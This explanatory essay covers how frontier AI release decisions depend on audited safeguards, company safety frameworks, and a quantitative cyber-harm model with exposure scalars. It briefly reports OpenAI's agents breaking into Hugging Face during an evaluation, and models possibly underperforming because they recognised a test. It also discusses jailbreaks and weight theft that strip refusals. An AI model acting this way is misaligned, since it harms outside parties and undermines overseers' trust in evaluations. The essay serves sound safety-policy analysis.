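# How the release of a frontier AI model depends on audited safeguards

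## What a release decision is, and where safeguards enter it

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Before a developer lets anyone outside its staff use one, it has to decide whether to release the model and in what form. This is partly a safety decision, because knowledge that helps a chemist or a network engineer can also help someone who wants to build a weapon or break into a company's computers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a policy for such decisions in September 2023, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had one. A developer can base its decision on what the model is able to do. It can also consider what people could do with the model once protections are in place, and then much of the decision depends on the protections and on whoever tests them.

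An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model on their own hardware and train it further. Most leading developers therefore keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text to the model and get text back. The developer can monitor and filter this text or cut a customer off, but it has no such control over people who run published weights themselves. A model's release condition is the form in which it becomes available: internal use only, trusted access (release only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked), a public API with or without filters, or open weights.

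A safeguard is any measure that reduces the harm people can do with a model without reducing the underlying model's capabilities. Examples include training the model to refuse certain requests, protecting its weights from theft, and running a misuse classifier, a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Because the model keeps its dangerous capabilities, attackers have a reason to bypass the safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across most requests in a domain, such as chemistry. Someone who steals the weights can train the refusals away.

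The companies' policies also refer repeatedly to capability thresholds and independent audits. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model's developer must apply stated safeguards. An independent audit is an examination in which a party outside the developer gets access to non-public information and states a conclusion.

### Two rules for release

Suppose tests show that a new model can guide a person with an undergraduate science degree through making a known biological weapon. A capability-only rule would bar the developer from releasing the model because it exceeds the capability threshold, while a safeguard-dependent rule would allow release if the safeguards met some standard.

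The capability-only rule requires only one kind of measurement, and its result doesn't depend on how inventive attackers become. But it also keeps the model from every legitimate user and ignores protections that work. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether anyone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and on how they test them.

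If that is right, the same model can warrant different decisions under different release conditions. It might be acceptable behind a filtered API but unacceptable as open weights, since the filter exists only in the API. The exposure scalar expresses this difference as the AI-enabled harm under a given release condition divided by the harm under public API access. Judging each release condition separately makes measurement much harder, because the developer must still find out what the model can do and must also estimate how well the safeguards hold against people trying to defeat them.

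### Testing the model before and after its safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, describe what goes wrong when a developer tests a model only before or only after applying safety measures. They define a pre-mitigation model as one with no safety measures applied, which refuses nothing and ideally shows the model's full capabilities. A developer that trains for helpfulness and refusal at the same time may not have such a version, and then has to build a "helpful-only" model. The post-mitigation model is the version users get, after safety training and filtering. Combining the two sets of results gives four cases.

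| | After mitigation, the model refuses dangerous requests | After mitigation, the model complies with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability before mitigation | Probably safe through an API and as open weights | Possibly safe to deploy now; the developer needs stronger safeguards before a more capable successor |
| Dangerous capability before mitigation | Possibly safe through a restricted API; no open weights, and strong protection against theft | No deployment in any form until the safeguards improve |

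A developer that tests a model only with its safeguards in place cannot tell whether the underlying model has dangerous capabilities, because a model that refuses every dangerous request looks the same either way. The difference matters once someone finds a jailbreak or takes the weights. Bowen and colleagues found that Google's reporting on Gemini 1.5 covered only the post-mitigation model. At the time, Google let customers fine-tune that model, meaning train it further on their own data, without restricting what the data contained, so a user could easily remove the refusals. Testing only the unprotected model does not show whether the safeguards work. Anthropic's reports on Claude 3 and 3.5 stated whether a "low-refusal" version had crossed thresholds but gave no results for the protected version, so readers could not judge safeguards that later models would need. OpenAI's report on its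 o1 model gave results for both versions.

The same researchers placed four 2024 models on the grid as an example. They measured capability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, chosen to track dangerous knowledge but look harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. To measure compliance, they had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70 to 75% of the questions correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and the other three with 10 to 15%. If 60% accuracy is too dangerous, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any deployment, o1 may be fit for an API, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe even as open weights. If accuracy up to 80% is acceptable, all four models move to the upper row.

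The choice of cut-off therefore changes the verdict on half the sample, and the exercise does not establish where the cut-off belongs. The researchers offer the numbers as an illustration, which seems right, because they had no access to pre-mitigation versions and a compliance rate of 10 to 15% on 39 requests is only about four to six answers. The requests were also straightforward, and a model that refuses a straightforward request may still comply when jailbroken. Bowen and colleagues therefore ask for a further test of how easily an adversary can get around the safeguards. Even that test gives only a lower bound on the harm, since testers cannot try attacks that nobody has invented yet.

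To justify a release, a developer has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The case can argue either that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that the safeguards hold. I think the first argument can be enough on its own, but the second also needs evidence of what the model could do without safeguards, because that determines how much protection is enough. Bowen and colleagues argue that, beyond supporting a single release decision, testing has to prepare the developer for the next model and for the worst case.

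### How the companies write the condition

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all write their policies in the safeguard-dependent form, though they attach the condition at different points.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches Critical must also have them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Outside parties test the safeguards when OpenAI judges that a deployment warrants it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided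 that overall risk does not rise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the revised structure an improvement but complains that the safeguard sections generally don't specify a level of assurance, and so commit OpenAI to rather little.

OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. It judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In July, OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, then made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement-learning training and evaluation that involves tools, for models above a stated capability. When the monitoring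 flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

In the same post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework itself, but it does not appear to have replaced the April 2025 text by the end of November. A separate document from May 2026, which explains how OpenAI's practices fit Californian and European law, keeps the older framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 November, gives the fullest account of current practice. It describes a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to internal use, and again to move from internal use to release. The Safety Advisory Group and the board committee "may" review and oversee these determinations, which is looser oversight than one would expect for a review that controls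 release.

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one can go on general release only after a corporate governance body within the company has found the safety case adequate. For the levels that concern automated AI research, the company also requires this review before large-scale internal use.

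For each threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. A model reaches the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons when it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. At that threshold, Anthropic commits to keeping misuse classifiers "at least as robust" as its first generation of them, along with access controls, bug bounties and security measures. The standard it proposes for the industry is a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee that it will. Neither the commitment nor the standard contains a number. The classifier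 commitment is relative to an earlier product, and the standard depends on how "strong" and "significantly" are interpreted.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the case for release relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks. Anthropic must obtain external review of a Risk Report, its periodic account of the dangers of its models, only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that matters to the conclusion. A model that has crossed only the biological threshold does not trigger this requirement. The Trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so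 a release need not wait for them.

It is unclear whether the compulsory review now applies. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a securities filing of 10 November that it had met the AI research threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has examined part of one report by agreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

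### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's condition was much stricter on paper until February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now commits to delaying only if it has, or is about to have, a model past the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

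Anthropic's reason is a collective-action problem. If one careful developer stops and the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the rule. The argument has some force, but it also means the binding promise is weakest in a close race, when one would most want it. Anthropic (2026) notes in its log of revisions that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and it has used that freedom. Reuters reported in November, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was voluntary, though, and outsiders could not have predicted it from the policy.

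A developer can also make its safeguards easier to satisfy without changing the rule that a model can't be released without them. The same log records that Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

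### How precise the frameworks are

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Under their criteria, a policy should pair each measurable sign of danger with a measurable level of safeguard performance, and explain why reaching that level keeps the remaining risk tolerable. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median was 21% on risk treatment, which covers what the safeguards are and how the company verifies that they work. Companies tended to promise to develop safeguards but left the details for later. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

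Companies scored no better on oversight. The median for risk governance was 20%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, which is a weaker check than an external audit. A company that adopted the best practices among its peers would score 75% on governance and 54% overall, so the immaturity of the science does not fully explain the low scores.

Stelling and colleagues based these scores on what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and graded whether a commitment was present more than how good it was. They also scored Anthropic before it rewrote its policy. Still, the finding about safeguards fits the newer texts, where the operative terms are "strong", "robust" and "sufficient".

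The companies still support the principle. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI proposed that every developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going past successive capability thresholds, and accepted that applying this standard would take some judgment. How firm such a rule is depends on how good a safeguard must be to count as "sufficient" and how anyone would verify that it is.

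## A model in which safeguards decide the verdict

A rule that requires "sufficient" safeguards needs a way to determine how much protection is enough. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose one for cyberattacks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a preprint of 20 July. They estimate how much extra damage attackers would do in a year if anyone could use a given AI model through a public API. They then calculate what fraction of that damage a release could allow before the yearly total passed a fixed limit. Most of the inputs are the researchers' own unsourced estimates, and they present the dollar figures as an illustration of the method, not a forecast.

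### Attempts, success rates and damage

The calculation splits cybercrime into ten pathways, each of which pairs a kind of attack with a kind of attacker. The expected harm of one pathway in a year is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average damage from a success. One pathway is ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays) aimed at large companies. Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year, a success rate of one half and damage of USD 4 million per success. That comes to USD 100 billion a year without any help from AI.

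Each of the ten pathways belongs to one of five attacker tiers, from AT1 (low-skilled and numerous) to AT5 (state-level). Anterola's team chose the values for each pathway so that together they add up to USD 500 billion a year, which is Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti's 2026 estimate of global cybercrime damage.

AI could increase the number of attempts, their success rate or the damage from each success. The worked example holds damage fixed and counts only the attempts that AI adds. If q is the number of extra attempts as a fraction of N, and P_AI is the success rate of those extra attempts, then

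added harm = q × N × P_AI × h

The example concerns Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. It assumes that ransomware attempts against large companies rise by 10%, or 5,000 a year. Six in ten succeed and each success costs USD 4 million, so this pathway adds USD 12 billion a year.

The success rate of six in ten comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten runs. An earlier report from the institute gave three of ten. Both AT3 pathways use the six-in-ten rate, but the other success rates are not based on such a test.

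| Tier | Pathway | Harm without AI (USD bn a year) | Extra attempts (q) | Success rate of extra attempts (P_AI) | Added harm (USD bn a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | Stolen logins through fake messages | 80 | 20% | 0.12 | 19.20 |
| AT1 | Off-the-shelf malicious software | 40 | 15% | 0.12 | 7.20 |
| AT2 | Business email fraud | 85 | 15% | 0.20 | 15.00 |
| AT2 | Ransomware against small and medium firms | 55 | 10% | 0.30 | 8.25 |
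| AT3 | Ransomware against large companies | 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 12.00 |
| AT3 | Data theft and extortion at large companies | 50 | 10% | 0.60 | 6.00 |
| AT4 | Unknown flaws used against well-defended targets | 25 | 5% | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| AT4 | Attacks through software suppliers | 35 | 5% | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| AT5 | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 18 | 2% | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| AT5 | Compromise on a national scale | 12 | 2% | 0.001 | 0.00 |
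| | Total | 500 | | | 67.90 |

The success rates for AT4 and AT5 are so low because most of the extra attempts at those levels come from less skilled people whom AI draws into elite hacking, and most of them fail. Anterola and colleagues also do not assume that a model of this level gives states much help.

About 73% of the added harm, USD 49.65 billion, comes from AT1 and AT2. By the same arithmetic, a model that never completed the 32-step attack would still add USD 49.9 billion a year, and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that completed it twice in ten runs, would add USD 55.9 billion. Completing that attack is the only capability in the estimate that anyone has tested, and it accounts for about a quarter of the total. The rest depends on an assumption about how much more phishing, fraud and ordinary malware AI will cause. Under that assumption, even a much weaker model would fail the test that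 follows if its developer offered it to the public.

### The exposure scalar and its parts

To get from public API access to another release condition, the calculation multiplies the added harm by the exposure scalar, s. Public API access has a scalar of 1. Open weights have a scalar of 2, because the developer loses all control over the model and people can build it into automated tools. For each release condition and pathway,

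s = A × C × T × D + L

The letters stand for access, capability retention, throughput, detection failure and leakage. Anterola and colleagues barely define these terms. A is presumably the share of would-be attackers who can get into the service, and C the share of the model's dangerous usefulness that remains despite its refusals and filters. T would then be how much an attacker can use the model under rate limits, and D the chance that the developer fails to notice and stop the misuse.

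The terms multiply because an attacker who uses the developer's service has to get past all four barriers. Four mediocre safeguards can therefore provide strong protection together. If each lets 30% of attackers through, only 0.8% get past all four. But this calculation is right only if an auditor measures each term among attackers who have already passed the earlier barriers. Someone who can fool an identity check may also be good at writing jailbreaks, in which case measuring each safeguard separately on ordinary attackers would overstate the combined protection.

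Leakage (L) is harm that never passes through the service, chiefly from theft of the weights, so none of the four barriers reduces it. If L were another factor in the product, a perfect identity check would set the whole expression to zero and theft would appear harmless. As a separate term, L sets a minimum for the scalar that better filters cannot lower. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of someone stealing and publishing the weights is 1% a year. Open weights have a scalar of 2, so the expected leakage is 0.02, or USD 1.36 billion a year at Mythos Preview level, even if no one misuses the API.

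Anterola and colleagues give scalars for five release conditions. They call them "uncited author priors", meaning their own starting guesses, and say they are targets for an audit. The table lists each scalar with the harm it produces at the central baseline of USD 500 billion and at the ends of that baseline's 90% confidence interval, USD 100 billion and USD 1 trillion.

| Release condition | Scalar, AT1 | AT2 | AT3 | AT4 | AT5 | Added harm (USD bn a year) | Range across the baseline interval | Below USD 1 bn? |
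|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 135.8 | 27.2 to 271.6 | No |
| Public API | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 67.9 | 13.6 to 135.8 | No |
| Safety-filtered API | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 39.3 | 7.9 to 78.7 | No |
| Trusted access | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.090 | 0.32 | 0.06 to 0.63 | Yes |
| Internal use only | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | Yes |

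### How the same model passes and fails

The harm reference in the main example is USD 1 billion a year. Dividing it by the added harm under public access gives the maximum allowable exposure:

s_max = 1 / 67.9 = 0.0147, or about 1.5%

A release passes if its safeguards cut harm to 1.5% or less of what public access would allow. With a stricter reference of USD 500 million, the limit is 0.74%. If the scalar differs between tiers, the average to compare with s_max weights each tier's scalar by the harm that tier would do with public access.

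For trusted access, the sum runs as follows.

| Tier | Added harm with public access (USD bn) | Scalar for trusted access | Added harm with trusted access (USD bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 26.40 | 0.001 | 0.026 |
| AT2 | 23.25 | 0.005 | 0.116 |
| AT3 | 18.00 | 0.009 | 0.162 |
| AT4 | 0.24 | 0.045 | 0.011 |
| AT5 | 0.01 | 0.090 | 0.001 |
| Total | 67.90 | | 0.32 |

With identity checks, the average exposure is 0.47%, about a third of the limit. The safety-filtered API has an average exposure of 58%, roughly 39 times the limit. Mythos Preview is equally good at hacking in both cases, so the difference comes from who can use it. Identity checks work best against the people who would do most of the damage. In these estimates, about one in a hundred AT1 attackers gets through the check, but nearly every state-level attacker does, because a state can pose as a legitimate customer or work through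 a front company.

Trusted access therefore passes partly because the attackers it cannot keep out are assumed to gain very little from the model. It would still pass if the extra AT4 and AT5 attempts succeeded as often as those attackers' ordinary attempts do, although its total would rise from USD 0.32 billion to about USD 0.49 billion. Ransomware and extortion against large companies (AT3) matter more than that assumption, since they account for half of what remains under trusted access.

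The scalars in the trusted-access row are very demanding, however. The entry for AT1 is one in a thousand, which has to cover everything, including leakage. Anterola and colleagues say only that trusted access could be sufficient if independent audits confirm that identity checks, monitoring, jailbreak resistance, account security and weight security together reduce exposure enough. They think internal use is the only condition that clearly passes.

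That verdict depends on a near-zero chance that someone steals the model, and it covers only misuse, in which a person uses the AI to cause harm. The calculation has no term for damage like that in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation even though no outside attacker had access to them.

### Where the method comes from

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which directly state how likely and how severe a harm must be to be unacceptable. Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. US aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle, because a dangerous ability matters only for the harm it leads to.

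Koessler and colleagues do not think anyone can yet estimate AI risk well enough to rely on risk thresholds. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about the attackers. A company that has to stay below a risk threshold also has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose their capability thresholds, and then base release decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, with risk estimates as a secondary input.

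Anterola and colleagues propose that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete the 32-step attack at all within a fixed computing budget. They say their calculation has a limited role, and they would keep this threshold even if the dollar figures changed. To avoid acting on one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. This requirement doesn't prevent that, because a single success always puts the lower end of the kind of interval they chose (Clopper–Pearson) above zero.

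The expected-harm calculation then determines how much the safeguards have to achieve after the trigger. I think this does more than inform a decision, since the output is a pass or fail for every release condition. The incentive problem that Koessler and colleagues describe also applies here, because a company that wants to release a model has a strong reason to be optimistic about its exposure scalar, and it holds most of the evidence.

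The calculation takes its structure from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). In that method, researchers first choose attack scenarios, break each into quantities such as attempts and success rates, and estimate the harm without AI. They then choose tests of AI ability and ask experts how the quantities would change if attackers had a model with a given test result. Experts give a best guess, a low and a high value, and their confidence that the true value lies between the low and the high. A computer simulation repeatedly draws values from these ranges to produce a distribution of possible harm. Anterola's team used single values throughout, without the expert panels or the simulation.

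*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025; cited in other papers as Barrett et al.) applies the method to nine cyber scenarios. The best AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk in seven of them. The researchers approached 43 security experts, nine of whom supplied estimates for one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts. Where the humans and the model judged the same scenario, the humans expected much larger increases in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

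The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about success rates. This is a problem for the Mythos Preview example, where the total depends mostly on the assumed number of extra attempts. There is also little other work to draw on. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, counts the two Murray papers among the few publications that form the field's foundation.

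The cyber study leaves out safeguards by assuming that attackers have complete access to a model's dangerous abilities, whether by getting around its protections or by using modified open weights. Murray and colleagues criticise existing safety frameworks because a developer who measures only capability cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce risk, but their own estimates do not measure that reduction either. The exposure scalar fills this gap, though it has less evidence to support it than any other part of the calculation.

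### How much the inputs can bear

The baseline of USD 500 billion could be too high by a factor of five or too low by a factor of two, and every dollar figure changes in proportion to it. Across that range, s_max falls from 7.4% to 0.74%. Anterola and colleagues therefore make strong claims only about public access and treat the trusted-access result as sensitive to the inputs. Even at the bottom of the range, public access adds USD 13.6 billion a year, which leaves a wide margin for error in the assumptions about extra attempts and success rates.

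The division of the baseline among pathways is weaker still, because the researchers chose the values to fit a total. The table implies that, without AI, attackers would carry out about seven operations a year costing USD 3 billion or more each. One could check this figure, and those in the other rows, against incident records. Anterola's team wants to eventually replace the whole table with data from victim surveys, insurance claims and ransom payments.

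Two estimates of how often AT3 attacks succeed also conflict. The test result is 0.60. The researchers also multiply the chances of passing each stage of an attack, mostly using values from the cyber study's scenario for smaller companies, and get 0.084, about a seventh as much. They do not resolve the discrepancy and use the test result. With the lower value, public access would add about USD 52 billion instead of USD 68 billion, so the choice does not affect the verdict.

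I think a more serious problem is that the example leaves out attackers who would have struck anyway. A gang that already sends fake messages can use AI to write better ones, but the formula raises the success rate only for extra attempts. The preprint's general equation does cover this effect. If existing attackers in AT1 to AT3 also reached the success rates in the table, public access would add about USD 164 billion a year and trusted access about USD 0.82 billion. Trusted access would then pass narrowly at the central baseline and fail at the top of the interval, whereas the published table has it passing throughout.

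The treatment of defence has the opposite effect. Security teams can use the same models to find and fix flaws or to detect intrusions, but the calculation sets the value of these uses to zero. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is weakest for phishing, email fraud and common malware, where they judge defensive AI to be most mature and where most of the estimated harm lies. They therefore test what happens if defenders cancel part of the AT1 and AT2 harm. The last column is calculated from their figures.

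| Share of AT1 and AT2 harm that defenders cancel | Added harm with public access (USD bn a year) | s_max |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.9 | 1.5% |
| 25% | 55.5 | 1.8% |
| 50% | 43.1 | 2.3% |
| 75% | 30.7 | 3.3% |

Even if defenders cancelled all of it, about USD 18 billion would remain, so public access still fails unless AI also helps large companies fend off skilled intruders. This seems a good answer for public access, but it doesn't help much in comparing the other release conditions, because who gets the defensive benefit also depends on the release. Trusted access might give defenders the model while keeping it from most criminals, whereas internal use gives outside defenders nothing. The calculation doesn't count these differences, so internal use will always look best.

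It would be hard to tell from crime figures whether any of this is right, because USD 67.9 billion is a rise of 14% on a baseline that nobody knows to within a factor of two. Murray and colleagues argue that one advantage of numbers is that people can check them, but that is easier with a prediction such as a tenfold rise in damage, which is clearly wrong if no rise shows up.

### What the limit and the reference point mean

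The USD 1 billion reference comes from SB-53, California's frontier AI law, which concerns single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause USD 1 billion in property damage. The calculation compares that figure with a year of separate crimes, most of them small. Anterola and colleagues accept the mismatch and say they use the figure only for its order of magnitude. They add that exceeding it does not mean any one attack would meet the legal definition.

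Someone who cared only about billion-dollar incidents would see much less danger in public access than the headline total suggests. Only the two AT5 pathways have average damage above USD 1 billion per success, and in the Mythos Preview example they together add about 0.0026 successes a year, or one every 380 years. Some attacks through software suppliers would also exceed USD 1 billion, since their average damage is USD 500 million and the example adds one roughly every three years.

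A single expected-harm figure cannot show this difference, because it is the same for a hundred thousand frauds of USD 10,000 as for one disaster of USD 1 billion. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators more often set several limits, at least for deaths, with an acceptable likelihood for each level of severity. They also describe ways to choose a limit, such as weighing costs against benefits or looking at the risks people accept elsewhere. Nobody has applied such methods to the limit of USD 1 billion a year, which is 0.2% of the assumed baseline. A higher limit would allow more releases, and nothing in the calculation rules it out.

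The meaning of a scalar of 1 is also unclear. The table has separate rows for a public API and a safety-filtered API, but large developers' public APIs already include refusals and often misuse classifiers, so an ordinary commercial release might belong in either row. The cyber study's assumption of complete access suggests that 1 should stand for a model whose safeguards have all failed, but the preprint never says so.

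The choice of reference service can decide whether a release passes. Suppose an audit finds that a new system lets through 2% of the harm that the reference service would allow. That 2% comes to USD 1.36 billion a year if the reference is the public API in the table, and the release fails, but only USD 0.79 billion if the reference is the filtered API, and the release passes. Auditors would therefore have to state which safeguards were switched on in the comparison before anyone could compare their result with s_max.

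### Why there is no figure for biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues start from the same equation for biological attacks, with casualties in place of dollars, but do not put numbers into it. Crime reports and test results provide some data on cyberattacks. Sophisticated biological attacks, however, have been so rare in modern times that the yearly number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the casualties per attack are hypothetical. Experts can still give estimates, but there is no record to check them against. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of attacks puts an upper bound on the risk in recent years, but this bound is of little help in estimating how much risk a more capable AI model would add.

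The chance of success is also harder to work out. The preprint divides an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. Some depend mainly on information, which AI can supply, while others depend on materials or on laboratory skills that are hard to learn from text. If an attacker must pass every stage, one very hard stage keeps the overall chance low even if AI helps a lot with the others. But if an attacker can get through a stage in several ways, treating it as a single obstacle understates the risk. Laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design may also be making the hard stages easier.

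The available tests do not cover these stages well. Leading models have reached the maximum score on some planning questions, and no indicator in the preprint's survey measures delivery specifically. Anthropic's trials of whether a model helps people write better protocols come closest to covering a whole attack. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and the figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, but Anthropic judged the later Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the published results had no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise. The models may also have performed worse because they recognised the test.

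s_max cannot be calculated without an estimate of harm under public access, because the harm reference is divided by that estimate. A developer could show that its classifiers cut access to dangerous biological help by 99% and still not know whether that was enough. Anterola and colleagues describe a threshold they hope to set once experts have estimated how much AI helps at each stage, which has not yet been done. The threshold would apply if the 90th percentile of the simulated increase in an attacker's chance of success exceeded a preset level, such as a doubling, and the increase came from the stages that now hold attackers back.

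## How the verdict changes when the safeguard parameter is uncertain

Anterola and colleagues estimate an exposure scalar of about 0.0047 for trusted access, against a maximum allowable exposure of 0.0147. Dividing the limit by the estimate gives a break-even factor of about 3.2, which is how many times larger than estimated the scalar could be before the verdict changes. Trusted access therefore still passes if its safeguards let through three times as much harm as estimated, but fails at four times. Anterola and colleagues don't give this factor. It is calculated from their own uncited priors, as are the other figures for trusted access below. It therefore shows the margin for error in their guesses, but doesn't measure how safe any real service is.

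### How much room the estimate leaves

The break-even factor also depends on inputs that have nothing to do with safeguards.

| Assumption | Added harm with trusted access (USD bn a year) | Break-even factor |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Baseline cybercrime of USD 100 billion | 0.06 | 16 |
| Baseline cybercrime of USD 1 trillion | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| Harm reference of USD 500 million | 0.32 | 1.6 |
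| Baseline of USD 1 trillion and reference of USD 500 million | 0.63 | 0.8 |
| Defenders cancel half of the AT1 and AT2 harm | 0.24 | 4.1 |
| Extra AT3 attacks succeed 8.4% of the time, not 60% | 0.18 | 5.7 |

With the higher baseline and the stricter reference, trusted access fails even if every safeguard performs exactly as estimated. An auditor who measured the scalar perfectly might still be unable to settle the verdict, because changing the baseline alone moves the factor between 1.6 and 16.

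The overall scalar is an average, so it also doesn't show which attackers matter most. The next table shows the effect of raising one tier's scalar at a time while keeping the others at their estimates.

| Tier | Estimated scalar | Scalar at which trusted access fails | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 27 times |
| AT2 | 0.005 | 0.034 | 7 times |
| AT3 | 0.009 | 0.047 | 5 times |
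| AT4 | 0.045 | above 2, the value for open weights | cannot change the verdict alone |
| AT5 | 0.090 | above 2, the value for open weights | cannot change the verdict alone |

AT3, the gangs that extort large companies, has the smallest margin before the verdict changes. Its scalar would have to reach 0.047, almost exactly the value Anterola and colleagues assume for AT4, the groups that exploit unknown software flaws. The verdict therefore depends on the guess that trusted access works about five times better against AT3 than against AT4. If it worked equally badly against both, the total would be USD 0.96 billion, just inside the limit. That guess needs checking, since the preprint lists AT3 among the attackers who may get in through front companies, hijacked accounts or insiders.

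AT4 and AT5 could have the open weights without changing the result, but only because the example assumes they gain so little from the model. The 27-fold margin for AT1 is small in absolute terms, because even at the failing value the safeguards would have to prevent 97% of the harm that low-skilled attackers could do with public access. If a weakness such as theft of the weights raised every tier's exposure equally, an increase of one percentage point would use up the whole margin.

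The preprint assumes that identity checks admit about 1% of AT1 attackers and nearly all AT5 attackers, and its scalars for those tiers are 0.001 and 0.09. If leakage is negligible, the remaining barriers (refusals and filters, rate limits, and monitoring) must together let through about a tenth of the harm that gets past the identity check. With a break-even factor of 3.2, that share could rise to about three tenths before the release failed. If the same proportion holds for the middle tiers, identity checks alone would leave roughly USD 3 billion of harm a year, and the release would fail.

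### Three rules for an uncertain estimate

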